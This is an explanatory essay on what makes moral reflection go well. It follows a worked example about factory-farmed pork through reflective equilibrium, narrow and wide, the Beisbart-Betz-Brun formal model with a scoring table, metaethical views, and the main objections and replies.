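# What makes moral reflection good: reflective equilibrium and moral views that move over time

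## What moral reflection is and what it could mean for it to go well

Moral reflection is thinking about what is right, wrong, good or bad with some readiness to change one's mind. People do it alone, in argument with others, and in response to things that happen to them. Over a lifetime it can lead a person far from the views they grew up with. Some of these changes look like improvements, some like corruption, and many like drift, and philosophers disagree about how to tell which is which. They disagree partly about how a person ought to reflect, and partly about what there is, if anything, for a moral view to get right.

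Suppose a woman called Ruth thinks it is wrong to kill a dog painfully for the taste of its meat. She buys factory-farmed pork most weeks and sees nothing wrong with that. Then she learns that pigs suffer in much the same way as dogs.

Ruth's predicament is a milder version of a well-known case from the philosopher Alastair Norcross. In *Puppies, Pigs, and People* (Norcross 2004), a man named Fred keeps twenty-six puppies in small cages in his basement, mutilates them and then butchers them. He does this because an accident left him unable to taste chocolate, and the brains of tormented puppies produce a hormone that restores the ability. Nearly everyone condemns Fred. Norcross asks how he differs from someone who buys factory-farmed meat knowing how the animals lived.

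Ruth's new belief about pigs is close to what the evidence supports. Writing about laboratory animals, the animal welfare scientist John Webster argued that an animal's capacity to suffer from fear depends more on its sentience than on its cleverness, so we can't simply assume that farm animals suffer less than dogs (Webster (2014), in *Ethical and Animal Welfare Considerations in Relation to Species Selection*). This means only that there are no good grounds for ranking pigs below dogs. Ruth's belief goes a little further, and we assume for the sake of the example that it is true.

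### Three ways to change a view about pork

Suppose Ruth comes to think that factory-farmed pork is wrong. She might get there by argument. A colleague puts Norcross's challenge to her, and she looks for a reason to reject it, such as that one shopper makes no difference to a huge industry. Norcross answers this objection with an example about chickens. If each American who eats chicken eats 25 a year, and the industry cuts production only when 10,000 people stop, then one person's stopping has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a cut that spares 250,000 birds a year, or 25 birds a year on average. Norcross admits that the threshold is a guess, but it doesn't affect the average, because a higher threshold makes the chance smaller and the cut larger in the same proportion.

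Ruth next argues that dogs are loyal and bright. But Fred could have picked dull, disloyal puppies and nobody would think better of him. She then points out that people care more about dogs. Norcross thinks this only describes a difference in human feeling and gives no reason for it. Ruth has no further reply and changes her mind about pork.

The argument leaves her with a conflict between her view of dogs, her view of pork and her belief that dogs and pigs don't differ in any relevant way. She could also have resolved it by deciding that killing dogs for their taste is fine. Norcross relies on hardly anyone finding that believable.

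Or Ruth might change through experience. She visits a pig farm and watches sows that have barely enough room to turn around. She already knew the facts well enough to pass a test on them, but after the visit they affect her moral judgment in a way they didn't before.

Or Ruth might change her mind under pressure. Her friend Daniel campaigns against pig farming and wants her to join him. He shows her footage from the worst farm he knows of and lets her think it is typical. He doesn't tell her that the farm closed years ago, and he makes it clear that their friendship will suffer if she keeps buying bacon. She gives in, and after a few weeks she shares his beliefs.

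All three versions of Ruth start with the same views and end with the same judgment about pork. If only the final view counted, the three changes would be equally good. Most people will feel that the argument improved Ruth's thinking and that Daniel merely got his way. One reason is that his methods had so little to do with pigs that, with different film and the same threat, he might have convinced her of almost anything.

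The farm visit is harder to classify. Seeing the sows may have made Ruth appreciate something she had known only in words. It may also have disgusted her, but watching surgery would do that too, and there is nothing wrong with surgery.

### Start, steps and end

The difference between moral judgments and principles helps to separate these cases. A moral judgment is a view someone holds about what is right, wrong, good or bad, whether in one case or in general. A principle is a general moral statement that someone proposes to explain and extend a set of judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* explains that generality alone does not distinguish the two, since people hold judgments at every level of generality. Ruth's belief that cruelty is wrong, for example, is a judgment. She is testing a principle when she checks whether "never cause severe suffering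 for a minor pleasure" accounts for what she thinks about dogs, bullfights and fur.

People mostly act from habit and reflect when a problem upsets the habit. In *Reflection and Morality*, the philosopher Charles Larmore describes this reflection as standing back from oneself. Ruth has to look at herself as she might look at a stranger and notice that this person treats two similar animals very differently. She also has to ask what anyone in her position would have reason to do. She does not have to be impartial about it. She may ask what her grandmother would have done, and Larmore thinks philosophers are wrong to look down on this. Standing back has no natural stopping point, because the principles a person reached by reflecting last year can look parochial this year. By this account, Ruth reflected a good deal when she argued with her colleague and very little under Daniel's influence,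 though her view moved just as far both times.

To assess Ruth's change, we can look at the views and conditions she started from, the steps she took, and the views she ended with.

Starting conditions matter because some judgments are poor material for reflection. Moral philosophers generally prefer to begin from considered judgments, which a person makes with enough information, in calm conditions and with no personal stake in the answer. Ruth has a stake in her judgment that pork is fine, since she likes bacon. There is evidence that this kind of stake affects moral judgment. In *When Meat Gets Personal, Animals' Minds Matter Less*, Piazza and Loughnan (2016) first asked 59 Americans about "trablans", an invented species on another planet in which they had no stake. The participants took intelligence into account, with 93.5% voting against hunting trablans for food when the description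 made them intelligent and 60.7% when it made them stupid.

The psychologists next gave British pork eaters the same information about pigs, tapirs or trablans. Readers of the flattering version rated pigs about as intelligent as the other two animals, so they had taken the information in. It raised the moral standing they gave tapirs and trablans, but not pigs. Familiarity could explain part of this, because people have had years to settle their view of pigs but no time to do so for trablans. A further study by Piazza and Loughnan makes it less likely that familiarity explains all of it. People expected that learning about pigs' intelligence would produce high moral concern, but their own concern stayed low when they learned about it.

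A 2020 survey in the United Kingdom, *Man's best friends*, similarly found that respondents accepted eating pigs more readily than their own beliefs about pigs' minds would predict. They were also reluctant to eat animals that the British do not usually eat, even when they thought those animals had little mental capacity. Custom may therefore explain some of what looks like self-interest. Whether the cause is custom or self-interest, a person in Ruth's position may know the relevant fact and fail to use it.

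The steps are whatever moves a person from one view to the next, such as an inference, a vivid experience or a threat. Bad steps can lead to a good result. Musschenga and Meynen (2017) give the example of an architect who alters a design at random and happens to improve it. They deny that this is progress, because only chance connects the later design to the earlier one. Other philosophers would count it as progress. In their survey of the field, *Moral progress*, Sauer, Blunden and colleagues (2021) distinguish a broad conception, on which any morally desirable change is moral progress, from narrow ones that count only some desirable changes. On the best-known narrow conception, people must bring the change about by using or improving their moral powers, such as moral reasoning and motivation. A tyrant's death from cancer may be a good thing without being progress in this sense. The long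 fall in European murder rates since about 1450 may not qualify either, if it came from states getting better at keeping the peace.

The narrow conception handles luck well, but it handles Daniel's film less well. The film worked on Ruth's compassion, which is clearly a moral power, so a rule that moral powers must play some part would not exclude his manipulation. The problem with that step has to do with how he engaged her compassion, so criteria for judging steps will need to be finer than this rule.

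Someone can also reason carefully and still end up with a bad view, for example if they start with an unshakeable commitment to a monstrous one. This is one reason to separate whether a person's view is justified from whether their values have improved. Ruth's judgment about dogs came from her upbringing. If she reads about animal suffering and finds good grounds for that judgment, she is better justified, but her values haven't changed. Conversely, if a blow to the head left her caring about pigs, and pigs deserve care, her values would have improved even though she could give no reason for them.

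T. M. Scanlon, a leading defender of reflective equilibrium, grants that a well-informed person can search conscientiously for agreement among their moral views and still not be justified in accepting the result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thinks we should retrace the person's search, find where it diverged from ours, and ask whose decision at that point was better.

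The kind of change also matters. Perhaps Ruth always believed that nobody should cause severe suffering for a pleasure of taste, but had assumed that pigs feel little. If so, learning about pigs corrected a factual belief, and her judgment about pork followed from values she already had. The farm visit taught her no new facts, but it changed how much weight she gave the pigs' suffering. That is closer to a change of values, and it is harder to assess because she can't determine whether the new weight is right by learning more about pigs.

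### What "better values" can mean

Whether anything else could tell her depends on what moral claims are about. Three views of this are especially relevant to reflection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) defines moral realism as the view that moral claims purport to report facts and that some of them are true. Many realists add that these facts do not depend on what anyone thinks about them. On this stronger version, values are better when they are closer to the moral facts. If factory farming is wrong, Ruth's values improved in all three stories, including Daniel's, and the quality of the steps matters mainly as a guide to whether she is likely to be right next time. People cannot make an action right by agreeing that it is. *Moral realism* (Dancy, 2011) compares this to a bomb, which people cannot make safe by agreeing that it is safe. Careful and honest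 thought does not guarantee the correct answer either.

Constructivism is the view that moral truths, if there are any, depend on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions of choice, and that no moral facts exist independently of such agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), Christine Korsgaard, one of the view's main defenders, holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them, while realists hold that the procedures are correct because they lead to answers that exist anyway. For a constructivist, better values are those closer to what the correct procedure would yield.

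For Korsgaard, who follows Kant, that procedure binds every rational agent. On Sharon Street's version, which Schwartz and Velasco (2019) take as their starting point, a normative claim is true when it follows from the practical point of view. If people's practical points of view differ deeply enough, Ruth and her butcher might each be right relative to their own. Pigs pose a special difficulty for any constructivist because they are not among the agents who do the agreeing. Their suffering can count only if those agents, or the conditions under which the agents choose, make it count.

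Subjectivism, in the strict sense, is the view that people who make moral judgments are reporting their own attitudes, so that "factory farming is wrong" means "I disapprove of factory farming". That judgment is true if the speaker does disapprove. Subjectivism is one of several views on which moral facts exist but depend on us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* illustrates this dependence with a diamond, which is made of carbon whatever anyone believes but is worth $1,000 only because people value it at that price.

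Strict subjectivism makes it hard to say that someone's values have improved. Ruth called eating pork fine last year and calls it wrong this year. On this view, both statements were true when she made them, and neither corrects the other. Her new view can be better only by the standard of her other attitudes. It may rest on fewer factual mistakes, fit better with things she cares about more, or be one she had wanted to hold. A subjectivist who wants to allow for more error can instead judge her views by the attitudes she would have if she knew more.

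The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the ability to make sense of moral progress and backsliding as part of what is at stake in the debate over moral realism. Sauer and colleagues describe accounts of progress that need no independent moral facts, so it is too quick to conclude that only realists are entitled to speak of improvement. On one account, moral norms improve as they get better at their function of overcoming failures of altruism. On another, we compare moral outlooks as we compare scientific theories, by their theoretical advantages over their rivals.

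All three views also give grounds for criticizing Daniel. Deceiving people is a poor way to lead them to the truth, it is unlikely to be part of any correct procedure, and it left Ruth with false beliefs that she would not want to have. The views differ on whether Ruth could take every step well and still be wrong about pork. A realist of the stronger kind says she could. A constructivist says she could not if her steps made up the whole of the correct procedure, though no actual person's steps do. A strict subjectivist thinks she could then be wrong only about her own mind.

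### Three positions on good reflection

A person can try to reflect well without first settling that dispute, and three positions offer a standard for doing so. In reflective equilibrium, the method John Rawls set out in 1971, moral views are justified when a person's judgments and principles agree after the person has revised each in light of the other. On a second view, values are better the closer they come to what an idealized self would endorse, meaning a better-informed version of the person reflecting under better conditions. On the trajectory view, the quality of reflection depends on the quality of its steps and its direction, not on how it compares with a final state.

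A moral-reflective trajectory is the sequence of moral views that a person or community holds over time, together with the steps that lead from one to the next. The phrase describes the subject of a family of views and isn't the name of an established school. Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell's *A Typology of Moral Progress*, which is mainly about societies, comes close to the central idea when it describes moral progress as improvement on the status quo, with no endpoint implied. Similarly, Ruth's change of mind about pork could be an improvement on what she thought before, even if there is no final set of moral views for her to approach.

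## How reflective equilibrium works

Everyone comes to moral questions with some moral beliefs already in place. When Ruth starts to wonder about pork, she already believes that cruelty is wrong and that dogs matter, and she can't set aside all her beliefs at once to check them from a neutral position. Reflective equilibrium is a method for reasoning from this starting point. Ruth can use a conviction without first proving it, but she must treat every conviction as open to question.

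### From rules of logic to principles of justice

The method began in the philosophy of logic. In *The New Riddle of Induction*, a lecture in his 1955 book, Nelson Goodman asked what justifies a deduction. The usual answer is that it follows the rules of inference, but those rules need justifying too. Some philosophers traced them to self-evident axioms and others to the nature of the human mind. Goodman thought a rule is valid if it fits the inferences people actually make and accept. In his view, people drop a rule when it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and they reject an inference when it breaks a rule they refuse to change.

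Goodman granted that this looks circular, since the rules and the inferences justify each other, but he called the circle virtuous. Each can correct the other, much as usage and definition do for an ordinary word. A definition of "fish" has to cover most of what people call fish, but people may also accept a definition that excludes whales because it is more useful.

In *A Theory of Justice* (revised edition, 1999), Rawls extends the idea to justice. He asks what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know whether they were rich or poor, or what talents and aims they had. He calls this imaginary situation the original position. To check that he has described it well, he compares the principles people would choose in it with his firm convictions about justice. If they clash, he can change the description or give up the convictions, and he goes back and forth until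 the two agree. Rawls treats the conviction that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust as a "provisional fixed point", which any theory of justice should fit. It is provisional because even a conviction like this may have to be given up. He is much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so he looks to the principles for guidance there.

The original position won't help Ruth, because Rawls says his theory leaves out how people should treat animals, and he does not claim that a contract could settle the matter. But reflective equilibrium works without the contract, so Ruth can weigh her judgments about pigs directly against principles about pigs.

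Rawls left some doubt about what the method is for. He compared a theory of justice to a grammar, which uses principles that native speakers could not state to describe their ability to recognize well-formed sentences. On this reading, seeking reflective equilibrium shows what people are committed to, not whether they ought to be. Kauppinen and Hirvelä (2022) report in *Reflective Equilibrium* that most later writers ignored this descriptive side and treated the method as a way of justifying moral beliefs. The philosopher Norman Daniels did the most to bring this about, with a 1979 paper reprinted in his *Justice and Justification* (1996). He hoped to make the choice between moral theories more tractable. *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* criticizes his reading of Rawls for turning a partly psychological idea into a deliberately non-psychological one. Daniels's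 version still became the standard one, and it is more useful for asking whether Ruth's reflection is good.

### The steps

Ruth starts by picking out her considered judgments, which are those she makes when she is informed and calm and has no personal stake. Rawls sums up these conditions as the ability, the opportunity and the desire to judge correctly. He also discards hesitant judgments.

Ruth's view that it is wrong to kill a dog painfully for its meat passes easily, but her view of pork fails because she likes bacon.

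The requirement that judgments be confident is more doubtful. In *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, Knight imagines two principles that give opposite verdicts on the same ten cases. Someone leans weakly towards the first principle's verdict in all ten cases, but is also certain of one verdict that follows from the second. If we discard the weak judgments, the second principle wins with one match out of ten. Knight finds it bizarre to ignore the other judgments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a person with far-right views who still feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. Discarding weak judgments would remove the ones most likely to improve this person's views.

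Other filters have critics too. The seminar handout *What Is Reflective Equilibrium?* (2007) points out that an outraged person may see a grave wrong more clearly than a calm one. It suggests including all the judgments and treating the reasons for distrusting some of them as background beliefs, which are open to revision like everything else. That seems better for Ruth, because excluding her view of pork at the start would settle the dispute before she had weighed anything.

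Next she looks for principles that account for both her judgments and the reasons she gives for them. She compares each principle with its rivals and considers the arguments on every side, including thought experiments such as Fred and his puppies.

When a principle and a judgment conflict, a person has to revise one of them. She may also want to revise a judgment that fits its principle perfectly. Suppose Ruth discovers that all her views about animals follow from the principle that how much an animal matters depends on how much people enjoy its company. Her views are consistent, but she may be ashamed of the principle once she sees it written down. Rawls called moral philosophy Socratic because people may revise their judgments in this way.

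She stops when her judgments and principles actually agree. According to the handout, if it were enough for her to notice no conflict, she could reach equilibrium by being lazy or bad at logic. Rawls warns that the next hard case may upset the balance, so she may have to resume later.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

Ruth could do all this while considering only principles that roughly match what she already thinks. She would then reach what Rawls later called a narrow reflective equilibrium, with her old outlook slightly tidied up. To reach a wide reflective equilibrium, she must also consider serious rivals to her outlook and the arguments for them. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind, and he accepted that a person's sense of justice might change radically in the process.

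Daniels thought the relevant arguments were inferences from background theories, which may come from philosophy, psychology, economics or other fields. One of his examples concerns what a person is. Rawls assumes that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one does not make up for a harm to another. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were less deep. If he is right, a benefit to one person can compensate for a harm to another, much as a benefit to me tomorrow can compensate for my pain today. Utilitarian principles then look more attractive.

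Kauppinen and Hirvelä give a longer example, in which a character named Oona wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes that hard work deserves a reward, that the state should tax people to provide a good life for everyone, and that the American economic system is unjust. She sets the last judgment aside because she suspects it comes merely from envy of the very rich. Two principles remain. One is that society should divide resources to maximize total well-being. The other, which is broadly Rawlsian, is that everyone should have fair and equal access to social advantage and that people should keep what they deserve under rules that do most for the worst-off.

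Oona also has a belief from outside ethics that could decide the matter. She thinks that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. If so, it is hard to see how anyone could deserve anything, and the first principle fits what remains of her views. But she also believes that the truths of metaphysics lie beyond human reason, and she trusts her ethics more than her opinions about free will. So she keeps the second principle and adjusts her judgments to fit it. She now thinks that hard work *entitles* people to a reward, whether or not they deserve it, and that taxes should pay for education and healthcare but need not guarantee everyone a good life. In a narrow search, she would not have had to consider how determinism affects her views on tax.

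A wide search risks counting the same support twice. Suppose Ruth defends eating pork with the theory that moral duties grow out of relationships, and people have relationships with dogs. If she believes the theory only because pork seems fine to her, it just restates that judgment. The theory adds support if she believes it for other reasons, such as what she thinks parents owe their children and friends owe each other.

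Daniels wrote this demand into the method as an *independence constraint*. The judgments that support a person's background theories must differ, to some significant extent, from those that support the person's principles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is convinced that nobody should be very badly off. They support this conviction with two theories, that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice and that nobody is responsible for their choices. But if they deny responsibility only because they already think nobody should be very badly off, the support is circular.

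Daniels also wanted a way to tell whether moral principles only happen to fit the cases a person has thought of. He compared this to a problem in science. A generalization may fit every observation so far by accident, and one reason to think it is a law is that it coheres with other well-supported theories. He wanted moral principles to pass a similar test.

### How far Ruth may change her mind

The philosopher Michael DePaul drew a different distinction, based on how tightly a person's first judgments constrain the later ones. In what he called the conservative version, Ruth revises her judgments only to remove conflicts among them, and she keeps whichever side of a conflict she was more committed to at the start. DePaul remarked that once she had listed her judgments and how strongly she held them, perhaps a machine could do the rest.

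On the radical version, which he preferred, she may revise any judgment as reflection leads her to, however firmly she once held it. She may even undergo something like a conversion, as some readers of Marx or Nietzsche do. Experiences other than philosophical argument also count. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the lives of black working-class women. The film contains no philosophy, but it may correct for his narrow experience. Ruth's visit to the pig farm counts on the radical version for the same reason. On the conservative version, it is hard to say why the visit should change anything, since she already knew the facts and had no new conflict to resolve.

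Knight sides with DePaul because the conservative version seems to assume that people start with as much moral truth as they will ever have. This is a strong reason, but the radical version needs a way to distinguish the farm visit from the misleading footage that Ruth's friend showed her, since both changed her by showing her suffering pigs. Knight asks people to seek out experiences that offset the biases of their earlier ones. This helps only in part, because people can misjudge the direction of those biases. The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends a middle position, which gives first judgments a weak presumption in their favour. A new consideration may dislodge them, but people shouldn't give them up without a reason.

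Rawls doubted that anyone could reach the full ideal of wide equilibrium, since nobody can examine every possible conception of justice and every argument for it. He wasn't sure that "every possible conception" was even a well-defined idea. He instead compared his theory with a few familiar rivals, and claimed only that this brought readers closer to the ideal. He also left open whether an equilibrium in the ideal sense exists and whether there is only one, since the views people reach may depend on the judgments they begin with and the course their reflection takes. Rawls thought it useless to speculate about these matters, but much of his critics' case against the method starts from these admissions.

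### The method as a formula

The steps above leave out how to choose between a judgment and a principle when they conflict. Ruth could pick one at random, or make whichever change seems more reasonable to her, but neither rule is precise enough for anyone else to check. *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (Beisbart, Betz and Brun, 2021) supplies a rule that a computer can follow.

Their model represents a topic as a fixed pool of sentences and the logical relations between them. A person's *commitments*, C, are the sentences they accept. The *theory*, T, is a consistent set of sentences from the same pool that serve as principles. The two may overlap because they differ in their role, not their subject matter, as Baumberger and Brun explain in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*.

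Beisbart and colleagues then score each pair of commitments and theory by three standards.

*Account* measures how well the theory matches the commitments. The score drops by one point for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and by 0.3 for each sentence that the theory implies but the person doesn't accept.

*Systematicity* measures how much the theory covers with how few principles.

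*Faithfulness* measures how well the current commitments preserve the initial ones, C₀. Each initial commitment that the person drops or reverses adds one penalty point, while new commitments add no penalty.

The overall score, which they call the achievement function, is a weighted sum:

Z(C, T | C₀) = α_A · A(C, T) + α_S · S(T) + α_F · F(C | C₀)

The weights α_A, α_S and α_F are zero or more and add up to one. The model turns penalty points into a score by dividing them by the number of sentences in the pool (counting a sentence and its negation once) and applying the function G(x) = 1 − x² to the result. Systematicity is G((p − 1)/n), where p is the number of principles and n is the number of sentences the theory implies. Because G squares its input, each additional penalty point lowers the score by more than the one before. In a pool of ten sentences, the first penalty point lowers account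 from 1 to 0.99, while the sixth lowers it from 0.75 to 0.64.

Holding the commitments fixed, the person adopts the theory that gives the highest score. They then hold that theory fixed and adopt the commitments that give the highest score. They repeat these two steps until neither changes anything. Beisbart and colleagues prove that the score never falls and that the process always ends. The final state may not be the best one overall, because each step improves only one side. There can also be more than one best state. In one of their examples, the starting commitments divide evenly between two incompatible principles, and two final states tie for the highest score.

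The model is simple. It covers narrow equilibrium, and background theories enter only through the logical relations that the modeller builds in. It also treats a person's commitments as equally strong, though most people would sooner give up a hunch than a conviction. Its great merit is to make explicit that a person has to decide how much weight to give simplicity compared with faithfulness to their initial commitments, a choice that informal descriptions hide. Baumberger and Brun describe the same tension as a conservative pull from the initial commitments against a progressive pull from the goals of inquiry. Some critics say the method is too conservative, but in the model that depends largely on the weight given to faithfulness. Beisbart and colleagues do not say what the weights should be. They suggest that the method itself might require particular weights, that the weights might vary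 with the topic, or that each person might be free to set them.

### Two equilibria for Ruth

A simplified version of this measure is enough to score Ruth's options. Suppose she begins with five judgments: killing a dog painfully for its meat is wrong, Fred's treatment of his puppies is wrong, bullfighting is wrong, buying factory-farmed pork is fine, and buying factory-farmed chicken is fine. The measure uses all five, including the two that a strict filter would exclude.

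She considers two theories. The first has one principle: never cause an animal severe suffering for a minor pleasure. Given the facts about farms, all five practices violate it. If she adopts this theory, she gives up pork and chicken.

The second theory protects companion animals, meaning the kinds that people commonly keep as companions. Its first principle forbids causing them severe suffering for a minor pleasure. This principle doesn't cover pigs, so to account for her view of pork she needs a second principle, which permits such treatment of other animals. She can now keep her views on pork and chicken, but she has to accept bullfighting because bulls are not companion animals.

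In the simplified measure, Ruth must take a view on all five cases. Account is the share of cases in which the theory implies her final view. Systematicity is one minus the ratio of extra principles to cases the theory settles. Faithfulness is the share of her first judgments that she keeps. The measure leaves out the squaring and the 0.3 penalty. The weights are those Beisbart and colleagues use in their examples.

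| | Where Ruth starts | One principle about suffering | Two principles about companions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing a dog for meat | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Fred's puppies | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Bullfighting | wrong | wrong | fine |
| Factory-farmed pork | fine | wrong | fine |
| Factory-farmed chicken | fine | wrong | fine |
| Account (weight 0.35) | | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Systematicity (weight 0.55) | | 1.0 | 0.8 |
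| Faithfulness (weight 0.10) | | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| **Total** | | **0.96** | **0.87** |

The principle about suffering scores higher than the rival theory, even though Ruth has to give up two of her first judgments to accept it and only one to accept the rival. It scores higher because systematicity has more weight than faithfulness in this example, and the ranking reverses if faithfulness has more. Someone who thinks Ruth should trust her upbringing over a neat theory will therefore rank the two the other way, and the arithmetic doesn't show that this person is mistaken.

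The totals also depend on how she counts principles. If she combines the two principles about companions into one long sentence, their systematicity rises to 1 and their total to 0.98, which is higher than 0.96. Beisbart and colleagues recognize this kind of problem and suggest leaving complicated principles out of the pool, but someone then has to decide which principles are complicated.

Ruth could stop at either outcome. If she begins with her five judgments and looks for the best theory, she picks the principle about suffering, changes her mind about pork and chicken, and stays there. Returning to her original judgment about pork would gain her 0.02 in faithfulness and lose her 0.07 in account. But if her butcher first persuades her of the principles about companions, and she accepts bullfighting before she looks at any alternative, switching to the simpler principle would gain her 0.11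 in systematicity and lose her 0.21 in account, because it contradicts three of the views she has come to hold. She stays where she is, with a lower score than she could have had, because no single change to her theory or her judgments would raise it.

A wide search gives her a better chance of getting out, because she has to compare the two packages as wholes and consider the arguments against the one she has. Norcross would ask her whether Fred's conduct would be any better if he had used animals that nobody keeps as pets. She would also have to say why an animal's pain should count more if its species is commonly kept as a pet, and whether she has any reason to think so apart from her taste for pork.

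### A method of inquiry

The method leaves so much room for choice that it may seem to tell Ruth little more than to think hard about everything. Scanlon largely accepts this charge. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he writes that wide reflective equilibrium absorbs other ways of arguing about ethics, and in that sense lets judgments and principles compete on equal terms. But he denies that the method is empty, because it rules out two shortcuts. Ruth may not declare one class of judgments or principles justified in advance, on some other basis, and build everything on it. She also may not exclude a whole class of considered judgments from the start, such as all her judgments about particular cases.

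Scanlon also finds the method's value in the work a person does while using it. As Ruth looks for principles that would account for what she thinks, she identifies her views, learns more about them, and perhaps changes them. On this view, critics who object that her first judgments have no special authority are focusing on where she starts instead of the work that follows.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä claim even less for reflective equilibrium. They count eight two-way choices that its defenders have to make, which gives 256 versions, and they doubt that even the best version guarantees justified beliefs in any sense tied to truth. They recommend the method as a responsible way to seek moral understanding. Someone can know that bombing innocent civilians is wrong while holding a moral theory that would permit it. This person doesn't understand why it is wrong, or what would have to be different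 for it to be permissible. People gain that understanding by connecting their judgments with principles and with the rest of what they believe, and Kauppinen and Hirvelä see no other feasible way for people to gain it.

Kauppinen and Hirvelä test the proposal on a case in which Anna and Bella both believe that people are morally required to kill at random now and then. Bella has never examined the belief. Anna has asked whether she formed it under conditions that tend to mislead people, and she has compared it with her other convictions and with rival principles. Because her starting points were extraordinarily unlucky, she found that it fits. Her belief is as false and unjustified as Bella's, but she seems to have inquired impeccably. The obvious alternative was to set aside all her moral judgments and look for self-evident axioms, as Peter Singer once proposed. Kauppinen and Hirvelä think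 this would have made her more likely to reach an abhorrent view, since she would have had no ordinary convictions left to check it against.

This defence fits Ruth better than it fits Anna, because Ruth starts from judgments most people would think reasonable. If she reaches the principle about suffering, she can explain to her butcher why pigs and dogs belong in the same moral category, and she knows that evidence of painless farming would change her view. If she settles on the principles about companions, she can at least tell him what she had to accept to keep eating pork.

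## Objections to reflective equilibrium and the replies

Kauppinen and Hirvelä use the example of Anna, who believes that morality requires random killing, to show that someone can inquire well and still be wrong. They took the belief from Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, two critics of reflective equilibrium who drew a harsher conclusion from it in 2010. Kelly and McGrath argued that if someone can follow the method faithfully and end up with this belief, the method can lead to unreasonable views.

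### Bad starting points

Richard Brandt stated the general worry in 1979. People begin from convictions they hold firmly, but he saw no reason to think that holding a conviction firmly makes it credible. The convictions might be no better than fictions, and in a passage Knight quotes, Brandt asks, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?"

Kelly and McGrath suggest that people should start only from judgments they are already justified in holding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most defenders of reflective equilibrium reject this restriction because people would have to decide what counts as justified before the inquiry meant to help them decide it.

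The philosopher Yuri Cath has a better reply to the case of random killing. He points out that a person would not normally keep one perverse judgment, because it would clash with everything else they think. The simplified measure from Ruth's example supports this. Suppose Anna starts with four ordinary judgments about killing and a fifth that she must kill at random. If she adopts a single principle against killing, she drops the odd judgment and scores 0.98. To keep all five, she needs a second principle for the exception, and her score falls to 0.89. But if all five judgments are that she must kill at random, a principle that requires it scores a perfect 1.

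Cath accepts that someone with thoroughly bad starting points and bad background theories could stay in a perverse equilibrium. He thinks this person would be very wrong, but doubts that they would be unreasonable. This reply may excuse the person, but it gives no reason to think their beliefs are true.

Knight answers Brandt more directly by arguing that we can't be certain moral truth is wholly independent of what people believe. If there is some chance that it depends on their considered beliefs, then a belief that someone holds after clearing away errors and self-interest is a little more likely to be true than one with no believers and no other evidence for it. But this argument supports Anna's belief as much as anyone's, and it leaves open how much more likely such a belief is to be true.

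Kauppinen and Hirvelä concede more to Brandt, which makes their position stronger. They think agreement among beliefs can increase the credibility those beliefs start with but cannot create justification from nothing, because false beliefs can support each other just as well as true ones.

Suppose three people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely to be correct beforehand. If each person is right 60% of the time and all three agree, the chance they are right is 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³), or about 77%. If each is right only half the time, their agreement leaves the chance at 50%. If each is right 40% of the time, it falls to about 23%, so agreement among people who tend to be wrong is a reason to believe the opposite.

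Ruth's judgments about dogs, puppies and bullfighting all come from one upbringing, so their agreement adds less than the calculation suggests. She also can't tell from their agreement whether they are closer to 60% or 40% reliable. Kauppinen and Hirvelä accept this consequence. On their version of reflective equilibrium, a person can believe that her starting points are reliable, bring all her views into agreement, and still lack justification because the starting points are in fact unreliable. Brandt's objection therefore succeeds against the claim that coherence is enough for justification. A defender who gives up that claim still needs some reason to trust ordinary moral judgments other than their coherence.

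### Equilibria that conflict

Ruth's butcher could reflect as carefully as she does and still settle on the principles about companion animals, while she settles on the principle about suffering. Critics including Ronald Dworkin and Sem de Maagt have asked how two conflicting views can both be objectively justified. Each view seems justified only for the person who holds it, which is relativism.

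Scanlon avoids this conclusion by denying that equilibrium guarantees justification. When Ruth compares the butcher's search with hers, she may find that they began with different considered judgments, adjusted them differently, or considered different principles. She may conclude that he decided better. If she can't fault either of them, she may judge the two views equally justified. Scanlon calls this pluralism, and judging two views equal seems no less objective than ranking one above the other.

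Disagreement also doesn't show that there is no moral truth. Kelly and McGrath themselves point out that realists about any subject expect even a good method to miss the truth sometimes.

This reply deals with the charge of relativism, but it makes the justification of Ruth's view depend on her comparison with the butcher rather than on the equilibrium itself. She also has to use her own judgments to make that comparison. If they diverged because he thinks companionship is what gives an animal a claim on us, each will think the other went wrong at that point. Scanlon's reply gives them a specific point to argue about, but they may never settle it.

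Scanlon has at times claimed more for the method. In his book *Being Realistic about Reasons*, he says that the truths about reasons are what a person would reach by carrying out the process "in the right way". The review *Being Realistic About Reasons* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that this must be false if justified beliefs can be mistaken. The objection seems right unless "the right way" means "the way that leads to the truth". In that case, Ruth can't use this standard to check her conclusions.

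### Several equilibria for one person

David Copp objected that a person's considered judgments can change while all the relevant facts stay the same, which makes them an unstable standard of justification. D. W. Haslett objected that, at a single moment, coherence can require a person to drop one of two contradictory principles without determining which.

Knight sees nothing wrong with drift as such. We would not want people to drift away from a moral outlook that was indisputably better than all the others, but no such outlook exists, and it is reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument or having a new experience. A moral realist can agree, because the moral facts may stay fixed while a person's grounds for belief improve, as happens in science. Knight replies that Haslett wants a way to choose between moral views without relying on anyone's judgment, which no method can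 offer.

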